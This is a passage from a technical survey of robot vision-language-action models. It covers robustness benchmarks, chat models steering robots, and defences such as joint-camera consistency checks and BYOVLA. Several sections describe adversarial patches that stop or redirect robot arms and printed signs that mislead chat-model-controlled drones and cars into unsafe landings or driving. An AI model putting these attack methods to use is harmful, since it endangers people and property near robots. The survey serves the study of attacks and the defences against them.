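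Another option is to make robot data look more like the data the VLM was pretrained on. *Actions as Language* (2025) uses Gemini to rewrite robot recordings as ordinary descriptions of subtasks and movements, then fine-tunes the VLM with LoRA. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that pretrained VLAs forget surprisingly little when they learn one robot task after another. The two findings don't conflict, because the second concerns robot skills, such as opening a drawer, rather than general knowledge, such as what a funnel is.

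### Changing one thing at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests whether a VLA depends on details of its training scenes, which ordinary LIBERO scores don't show. It uses 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, changing the camera, lighting, background, object layout, robot's starting position, image noise or wording of the instruction, one at a time. THE COLOSSEUM (2024) is an earlier benchmark of this kind.

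*Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut* (Lin, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on it after training them only on the original demonstrations. Two are VLAs, and the other two, FAST-WAM and ImageWAM, are world-action models, which also learn to predict future images.

| Model | Original scenes | New lighting | New layout | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 87.8% | 82.4% | 64.0% | 58.3% |
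| MolmoAct2 | 93.5% | 84.9% | 55.9% | 39.4% |
| FAST-WAM | 97.6% | 78.2% | 60.7% | 16.4% |
| ImageWAM | 98.1% | 97.7% | 77.7% | 82.2% |

FAST-WAM and ImageWAM scored almost the same in the original LIBERO scenes, but their scores differed by 66 points when the camera view changed. Ordinary LIBERO scores are therefore of very little use in choosing between them for a robot whose camera might get bumped.

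The four models started with untrained action experts and had none of the robot pretraining that π0.5 normally receives, so these figures do not show π0.5's best performance. Training on many robots and homes may teach a model to cope with some of these changes.

### A basket moved by five centimetres

A small change in an object's position can make a VLA fail. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a fine-tuned VLA that put a can of soup in a basket, as in its demonstrations. When the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the VLA put the soup on the floor. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark in which moving objects slightly reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to 0% and that of π0.5 to at most 38%.

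To find out what the policy had learned, researchers recorded the internal activations of π0.5's action expert during one task, then wrote them back into the expert while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. If the activations meant "go to the cup", the arm should have looked for a cup in the new scene, but it followed the old task's path 99.6% of the time over 1,968 simulated episodes. The effect was much weaker in two other VLAs, at 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5.

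They repeated the experiment on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres. With the recorded activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and either closed its gripper on nothing or picked up whatever else was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy's movements are tied to fixed positions in the workspace. Their experiment supports this for the activations they copied, but those came from two of the last layers in an 18-layer expert. At that depth, the network has probably turned "go to the cup" into particular movements, so replaying the activations would send the arm to the old position even in a policy that normally tracks objects well. Without the recorded activations, the real arm did go to the moved object. The basket example and the earlier benchmark are therefore better evidence of brittleness than the 99.6% figure.

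The study's tests of instructions are easier to interpret. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, still succeeded in 96% of LIBERO's Object tasks, where the target is clear from the scene. In the Goal tasks, which all share one scene, it succeeded in 12%. When the experimenters told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a simple probe of each model's late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy, so the information had reached those layers even though the policy made little use of it.

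### Shortcuts from sight to action

Lin and colleagues call a similar problem with images a vision–action shortcut. If the basket is always beside the same table edge in the demonstrations, a policy can learn to aim relative to the edge instead of the basket. Their remedy, Latent Interface Training (LIT), has two stages.

In the first, the action expert trains without images. It receives the instruction, the robot's current state and the pose that the gripper should reach at the end of the next chunk of actions. It can learn how to reach a given pose but can't learn to rely on visual cues such as a table edge.

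The second stage adds the camera. A set of 100 tokens collects information from the VLM, and the action expert can receive visual information only through them. A small decoder also has to work out the target pose from these tokens, which gives the training loss

L = L_action + 0.3 · ‖ĝ − g‖²

where g is the pose the demonstrator reached and ĝ is the decoder's estimate. The penalty pushes the tokens to represent where the gripper should go. Nobody has to supply the pose when the robot is in use.

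With the same total number of training steps, LIT raised average success on LIBERO-Plus for all four models. The gains ranged from 3.9 points for ImageWAM to 10.7 for π0.5, whose success with new camera views rose from 58.3% to 80.3%. When Lin and colleagues gave MolmoAct2's action expert direct access to the VLM's visual features again, the model's average success in LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes fell from 71.9% to 67.7%, but its score in the original scenes did not fall.

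LIT also improved MolmoAct2 on a real robot, but less consistently. The robot had to put toy bricks in a box, sweep up trash and move an egg from a pan to a bowl.

| Condition | Standard training | With LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene (75 trials) | 74.7% | 88.0% |
| New lighting (30 trials) | 53.3% | 70.0% |
| Distractor objects (30 trials) | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Top camera only (30 trials) | 30.0% | 46.7% |

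In each altered condition, one task improved by more than the total gain, because the other two did worse overall. Under new lighting, for example, successes on the egg task rose from 3 in 10 to 9, while the combined total for the other two tasks fell by one. With only the top camera, successes on the sweeping task rose from 1 to 8, while the combined total for the others fell by two. LIT may have fixed something particular to those tasks, and three tasks are too few to tell how often it would help elsewhere.

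### Seeing the object or acting on it

When a VLA misses a basket that has been moved, its features may not record the basket's position accurately, or the policy may not have learned to use the position they record.

The LIBERO-Plus results fit the second explanation better. New lighting, which changes how objects look but not where they are, lowered the four models' scores by 0 to 19 points. Scores fell by 16 to 81 points with a new camera view, which usually leaves the objects easy to recognize but changes how a position in the image corresponds to a movement of the arm.

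LIT's ablations also suggest that missing position information is not the main problem. If it were, training MolmoAct2 to predict the target pose, without changing how its visual features reach the action expert, should have helped more. That training raised the model's LIBERO-Plus average by only 1.8 points, compared with 8.3 for the complete method.

But the freezing experiments show that vision matters too. Fine-tuning the vision encoder helped OpenVLA a lot in familiar scenes, so pretrained encoders apparently lack some of the spatial detail that a gripper needs. A probe could test this more directly by reading the basket's position from the features during failed attempts. If the probe located the basket correctly while the arm went elsewhere, better vision would not fix the failure.

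### Chat models that steer robots directly

In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps, while other software moved the robot. General chat models kept to this planning role until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and briefly led the RoboDojo robot benchmark, ahead of models built for robots.

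*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 trials of Astra. The model received camera images and the robot's state, then specified how far to move and turn the gripper, up to 20 centimetres and 90 degrees at a time. An ordinary controller carried out the movement and returned new images. For each of the paper's comparisons, the table shows Astra alongside the best-performing trained policy.

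| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | altered scenes, one arm | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | two arms | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| UniVTAC | tasks that need touch | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| RoboDojo | varied, difficult tasks | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| RoboCasa GR1 | humanoid with fingered hands | 19.0% | 60.5% |

Astra had no training on these benchmarks, but its prompt included a demonstration with images, written steps and recorded movements. On five difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks, it succeeded 64% of the time without a demonstration and 86% with all three parts. Written steps alone raised success to 78%, while images alone didn't help. CoRP, a small policy, did about as well as Astra on RoboTwin, but only after training on thousands of demonstrations.

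Astra did better on altered scenes than the four models that Lin and colleagues trained. It hasn't learned to reach for a fixed place on a particular table, which may be why a new view affects its performance less. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also found that Astra outperformed existing methods in simulation, and that standard limits on the number of steps can make it look less capable than it is.

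Zhou and colleagues tested how much vision limited Astra by giving it increasingly good information about distance on four demanding tasks, with 40 trials per condition. It succeeded in 47.5% of trials with images alone and 60.0% when also given the camera's position and settings. Even with a perfect depth map from the simulator, it succeeded in only 67.5%. In three examples, its own distance estimates were off by an average of two to four centimetres, enough to miss a drawer handle.

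Many of the other failures occurred because Astra did not predict what a movement would do. In one task, it opened a drawer to put a bowl inside, and the open drawer blocked the way to the bowl. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time on a new set of tasks that required careful turning and alignment, and in 40% of trials on real robots. On the real robots, it handled basic pick-and-place tasks reliably but failed some of the more constrained tasks every time.

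Astra is also slow. An average LIBERO-Plus attempt took 7.8 minutes, about nine times as long as with the trained policies, and a RoboDojo attempt took 28 minutes. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had Astra control a simulated humanoid for 30 seconds of movement. This took 250 calls of about 40 seconds each, nearly three hours in total, and the simulator had to pause during every call.

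The same team combined Astra with π0.5. Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the gripper into position, then π0.5 took over for contact with the object. Together they succeeded in 48% of trials on selected RoboDojo tasks.

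## Images made to mislead the vision model

The perception errors described so far were accidental, such as Detic labelling the floor as a table. An attacker can also cause errors deliberately by putting a specially designed image in front of the camera. Reusing pretrained models may make this easier, because many robot policies contain DINOv2, SigLIP or CLIP, which anyone can download. An attacker who finds an image that misleads one of these encoders may be able to mislead many policies at once.

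### How much the models share

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the visual features of two VLAs are, given the same images. A linear formula that predicts the second model's features from the first's explained about 65% of the variation in the second's features. To the extent that the formula holds, an image that shifts the first model's features will also shift the second's.

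An attack designed on one encoder may be less likely to fool a policy that uses a different one. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested attacks on programs that use frozen encoders to recognize AI-generated pictures. Attacks designed on other encoders fooled the DINOv2 program only 8–10% of the time. Attacks designed on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP program 31% of the time and the one using Swin, another encoder, 28% of the time. DINOv2 may therefore give some protection against attacks designed on other encoders, but an attacker can also download DINOv2 and design attacks on it.

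### A patch in the camera's view

An adversarial patch is a small picture whose pattern a program has adjusted to change a model's output. Wang, Han and colleagues tested patches on OpenVLA in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024). They designed some to make the robot's movements as wrong as possible and others to produce a particular movement.

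Without a patch, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its attempts at the simulated LIBERO tasks. With a square of random noise in view, it failed 28.3%, and with the most effective patch, it failed every time. The patches didn't cover the robot or any of the objects.

The program used a model's gradients to adjust the pattern, so the attacker needed the weights of that model. This could be a different version of the model under attack. A patch designed on the version of OpenVLA for LIBERO's Long tasks also defeated the versions for the other three task groups. So did a patch designed on the original OpenVLA, which was trained on real robot recordings.

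### Patches that work on other policies

Lu and colleagues tried to make a patch that also works on models the attacker can't inspect. They designed it on OpenVLA and tested it on OpenVLA-OFT, the faster version. One OpenVLA-OFT model, trained on all four LIBERO groups, succeeded 98% of the time without the patch and 6% with it. Four others, each trained on one group, fell from an average of 97% to 44%. When the patch was designed on the OpenVLA trained on real recordings, the first model succeeded 40% of the time and the other four averaged 62%.

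The same approach hardly worked on π0, whose success rate fell from 92% to between 84% and 86%. OpenVLA-OFT started from OpenVLA's weights, so the two share the whole network, not just the encoders. π0 and OpenVLA both use encoders derived from SigLIP, but their developers trained those encoders further on different data. Starting from the same encoder was evidently not enough for a strong attack.

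A year later, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, got much better transfer to π0. They designed a patch using FAST-WAM, a world-action model, and laid it on the tabletop under the object the robot had to pick up. They had access only to FAST-WAM and used the patch unchanged on the other models. The table shows success rates over 400 simulated trials per condition.

| Policy | No patch | Random pattern under the object | Designed patch under the object | Designed patch elsewhere on the table |
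|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-WAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 76–85% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 80–91% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 77–88% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 75–86% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 50–77% |

The patch was a square 25 centimetres wide, and part of its effect came from changing the surface under the object. For FAST-WAM, a random pattern caused more than half of the total loss. For the other four policies, the design mattered more. Moving the patch away from the object weakened it greatly, so an attacker would need to know which object the robot will handle.

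The attacker also had some control over which part of the task failed, depending on where the patch was placed. In tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second one. The robots completed only 10 of 300 attempts, but in 87% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly.

When attackers can't inspect a robot's model, making the robot do something specific seems to be harder than making it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes patches that make a robot carry out a different task from the one in its instruction. Patches made for one variant of a vision-language-action model worked at most 12% of the time on another variant.

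### Results on real robots

Wang, Han and colleagues' patch made every attempt fail in simulation, but it succeeded in only about 43% of 100 trials on a real arm. Patches tend to be weaker outside the simulator, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because real scenes have more clutter, motion blur and distortion from the viewing angle. A real robot also smooths its movements, which can absorb some wrong commands.

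However, other tests on real robots showed strong effects. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026), an arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. In the task-redirection study, a printed patch on the wall made an arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials. An older kind of patch did so in 4 of 15 trials, but the difference could be due to chance.

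*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) clearly shows that a printed patch can stop a robot arm. The arm stopped moving when the experimenters put the patch in view, resumed its task when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. The patch was designed to look like an ordinary picture, which makes it harder for people to notice. In simulation, the attack succeeded every time when the attacker had access to the model's weights and 79–86% of the time without it. A harmless patch scored 39.5% on the same measure, so any new object might have caused some of the failures counted as successful attacks.

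In these experiments, the robot's camera was fixed or the experimenters chose where to put the patch. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a patch would affect a robot that moves through a home and sees the patch from changing distances and angles.

### Signs that a model obeys

A model that can read is open to a simpler attack, in which the attacker puts written text where the model will see it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs against drones and vehicles controlled by chat models. In the three tasks, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, a drone had to find a police car, and a car had to decide what to do at a crossing with pedestrians.

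The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign. The images for the first three tasks were not used to design the signs. In the last two rows, another vehicle blocked a small robot car's path, and the attacker wanted the robot car to drive on.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
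| Choose a roof | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find a police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Drive at a crossing | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The robot-car figures count decisions about photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. Burbano and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in a simulator, where a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one with debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When the roof with debris had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone landed on it in 92% of runs.

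One of GPT-4o's explanations included a warning that the robot car might hit something if it moved forward, but the model still instructed the car to proceed because of the text on the sign. Better text recognition may make a model easier to attack. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o's stronger text recognition explains why the signs worked better on it than on InternVL2.5 in new images.

The attacker didn't need the models' weights, but did need to query the same model, know its task and written instructions, and have pictures of similar scenes. The sign's wording mattered most. When GPT-4o was choosing a roof, poorly chosen words in optimized colours worked 6% of the time, good words in plain colours 26%, and good words in optimized colours 73%. Signs designed for a single image worked on 84% of the images they were made for but only 48% of new ones. Both chat models date from 2024, so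 success rates may differ for current models.

Patches and signs exploit different weaknesses. When Burbano and colleagues tried an ordinary adversarial patch on a third chat model in the landing task, it worked only 10% of the time. Enlarging the patch to 64% of the image raised the success rate to 40%, but nobody could hide a patch that large. The researchers suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning made it harder to mislead with a patch, whereas a sign can steer that reasoning.

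An attacker can also reach a robot's planner through speech, web pages or the robot's stored memories, according to *AuthGuard-R* (2026). The paper cites attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot from moving.

Making the robot ignore written text as a defence would also make it ignore a road worker holding a stop sign. Accepting instructions only from known people could work in a household but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues argue that the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task, but they did not test a defence that does this.

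### Alarms for failing policies

A failure detector monitors a policy as it runs and raises an alarm when the task seems to be going wrong. Many recent detectors, including several that build on *SAFE* (2025), calculate a failure score sₜ at each time step t, often from the policy's internal features. The alarm sounds at the first step where

sₜ ≥ ζₜ

The threshold ζₜ comes from recordings of successful runs. It changes over time because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others.

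*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that the developer sets a limit on the share of successful runs that may trigger a false alarm. With a limit of 5%, a robot that would have completed 200 tasks may stop needlessly in about ten of them. A stricter limit reduces these interruptions but makes the detector detect real failures later or miss them.

The limit holds only if new runs resemble the runs used to set the threshold. In a new room or under new lighting, a policy that is working well may produce higher scores and set off more false alarms. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more reliable in such conditions by including altered scenes in their training and calibration.

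*FailureSpot* (2026) describes another kind of detector, which needs no training. It compares the overlapping parts of consecutive action chunks and treats disagreement as a sign of trouble. It could miss a patch that produces the same wrong action every time, such as one that holds the arm still.

A failure alarm doesn't identify the cause, and current methods are poor at finding it in new tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a detector on a real robot classified the type of failure correctly 54–57% of the time in familiar tasks. In unfamiliar tasks, its accuracy was 13–22%, about the same as guessing (20%). When the cause is unknown, the safest response is usually to stop the robot. Stopping can prevent damage, but an attacker who only wanted to interrupt the robot still succeeds.

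### Checking the camera against the joints

Wang, Li and Xu use the sensors in a robot's joints, which a printed patch can't affect. They noticed that patches effective across many tasks tend to distort how a VLA represents the robot itself. Some suppress the features of the real arm. Others create features like those of a second arm at the patch's location, which fits Wang, Han and colleagues' observation that some of their patches resembled robot joints.

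The defence first calculates from the joint angles where the arm should appear in the image. It then checks which parts of the image have robot-like features and measures the mismatch:

D = √(Σₖ wₖ · dₖ²)

Here wₖ is the share of the robot-like features at image location k, and dₖ is the distance from there to the nearest place where the arm should be. If all the robot-like features lie on the arm, D is 0. If a patch draws a quarter of them to a spot eight grid squares from the arm, D is √(0.25 · 64) = 4. When D is too high, the program hides the most suspicious parts of the image from the encoder.

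The defence raised OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO from 0% to 64% when one of Wang, Han and colleagues' patches was in view. Without a patch, the average was 68% whether or not the defence was on, so false alarms did little harm in those tests. On the real arm, the defence detected the patch in all 20 trials, and successes rose from 5 to 16.

The joint check also recognized a picture of a second robot arm, which image-only detectors often missed. It remained accurate under new lighting and backgrounds. When Wang, Li and Xu designed patches to evade it, the patches that succeeded were about as harmless as random noise. The researchers tried this with only one type of attack on one group of tasks.

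The method requires a calibrated camera and a 3D model of the robot. Its main weakness is that it can't detect an attack that changes only how the policy perceives objects. A sign with an instruction to proceed would probably go undetected, because it doesn't change where the robot appears to be. Liu and colleagues' patches, which target a chosen object, would be a useful test.

### Changing the encoder or the image

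Developers can also train the encoder on attacked images to make it resist them. This is harder when a larger model depends on a frozen encoder. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that the SigLIP encoder inside the VLM PaliGemma can't be hardened this way without retraining the whole VLM, and proposes processing the image before the encoder receives it. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) tries to avoid repeating the training for every task. It hardens the encoder on some tasks, then transfers the resulting weight changes to policies for others.

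BYOVLA leaves both the encoder and the policy alone and edits distracting objects out of the image. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, describe how it works:

1. GPT-4o receives the first image and the instruction, and lists everything that is irrelevant to the task.
2. A segmentation system that includes SAM 2 outlines each item on the list.
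3. The program blurs one item at a time and measures how much the policy's planned movement changes.
4. If the movement changes by more than 2 millimetres on average, an image editor removes the item and fills in the background. Otherwise the item stays.

For a distracting background, the program adds noise instead of blur and recolours the area instead of removing it.

Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a real arm in a toy kitchen. In a tidy scene, the policy Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA brought it back to 67%. OpenVLA put an eggplant in a pot every time in a tidy scene. Distractors also lowered its success rate by 40%, but BYOVLA recovered only some of the loss, partly because GPT-4o often overlooked some of the objects.

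The third step is needed because editing can hurt performance. When the program removed every irrelevant object, whether or not it affected the policy, Octo did not return to 67%. Hancock and colleagues think this is because Octo was trained on cluttered scenes, so images without the clutter were less like its training data. With OpenVLA, removing every irrelevant object worked about as well as removing only those that affected the policy.

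A more serious risk is that GPT-4o will label something the robot needs to see as irrelevant. If that thing is an obstacle and the policy is sensitive to it, BYOVLA will erase it from the image, and the arm may hit it. The Atari agents had a similar problem in River Raid, where masks removed the river banks that the player had to avoid.

BYOVLA also took about two seconds to find and edit the objects when used with Octo, which otherwise makes 13 decisions per second. In most of the tests, BYOVLA chose what to remove only once, at the start, which works if nothing in the scene changes. If a person reached across the table, the program would have to check again throughout the task.

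Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA with ordinary kitchen objects, not adversarial patches. In principle, BYOVLA should remove a patch, because it is irrelevant to the task and strongly affects the policy. But GPT-4o first has to list the patch as something to remove, and GPT-4o is one of the models that Burbano and colleagues misled with written signs. If a sign made GPT-4o leave the patch off the list, or put the target on it, an attacker could use the defence against the robot.
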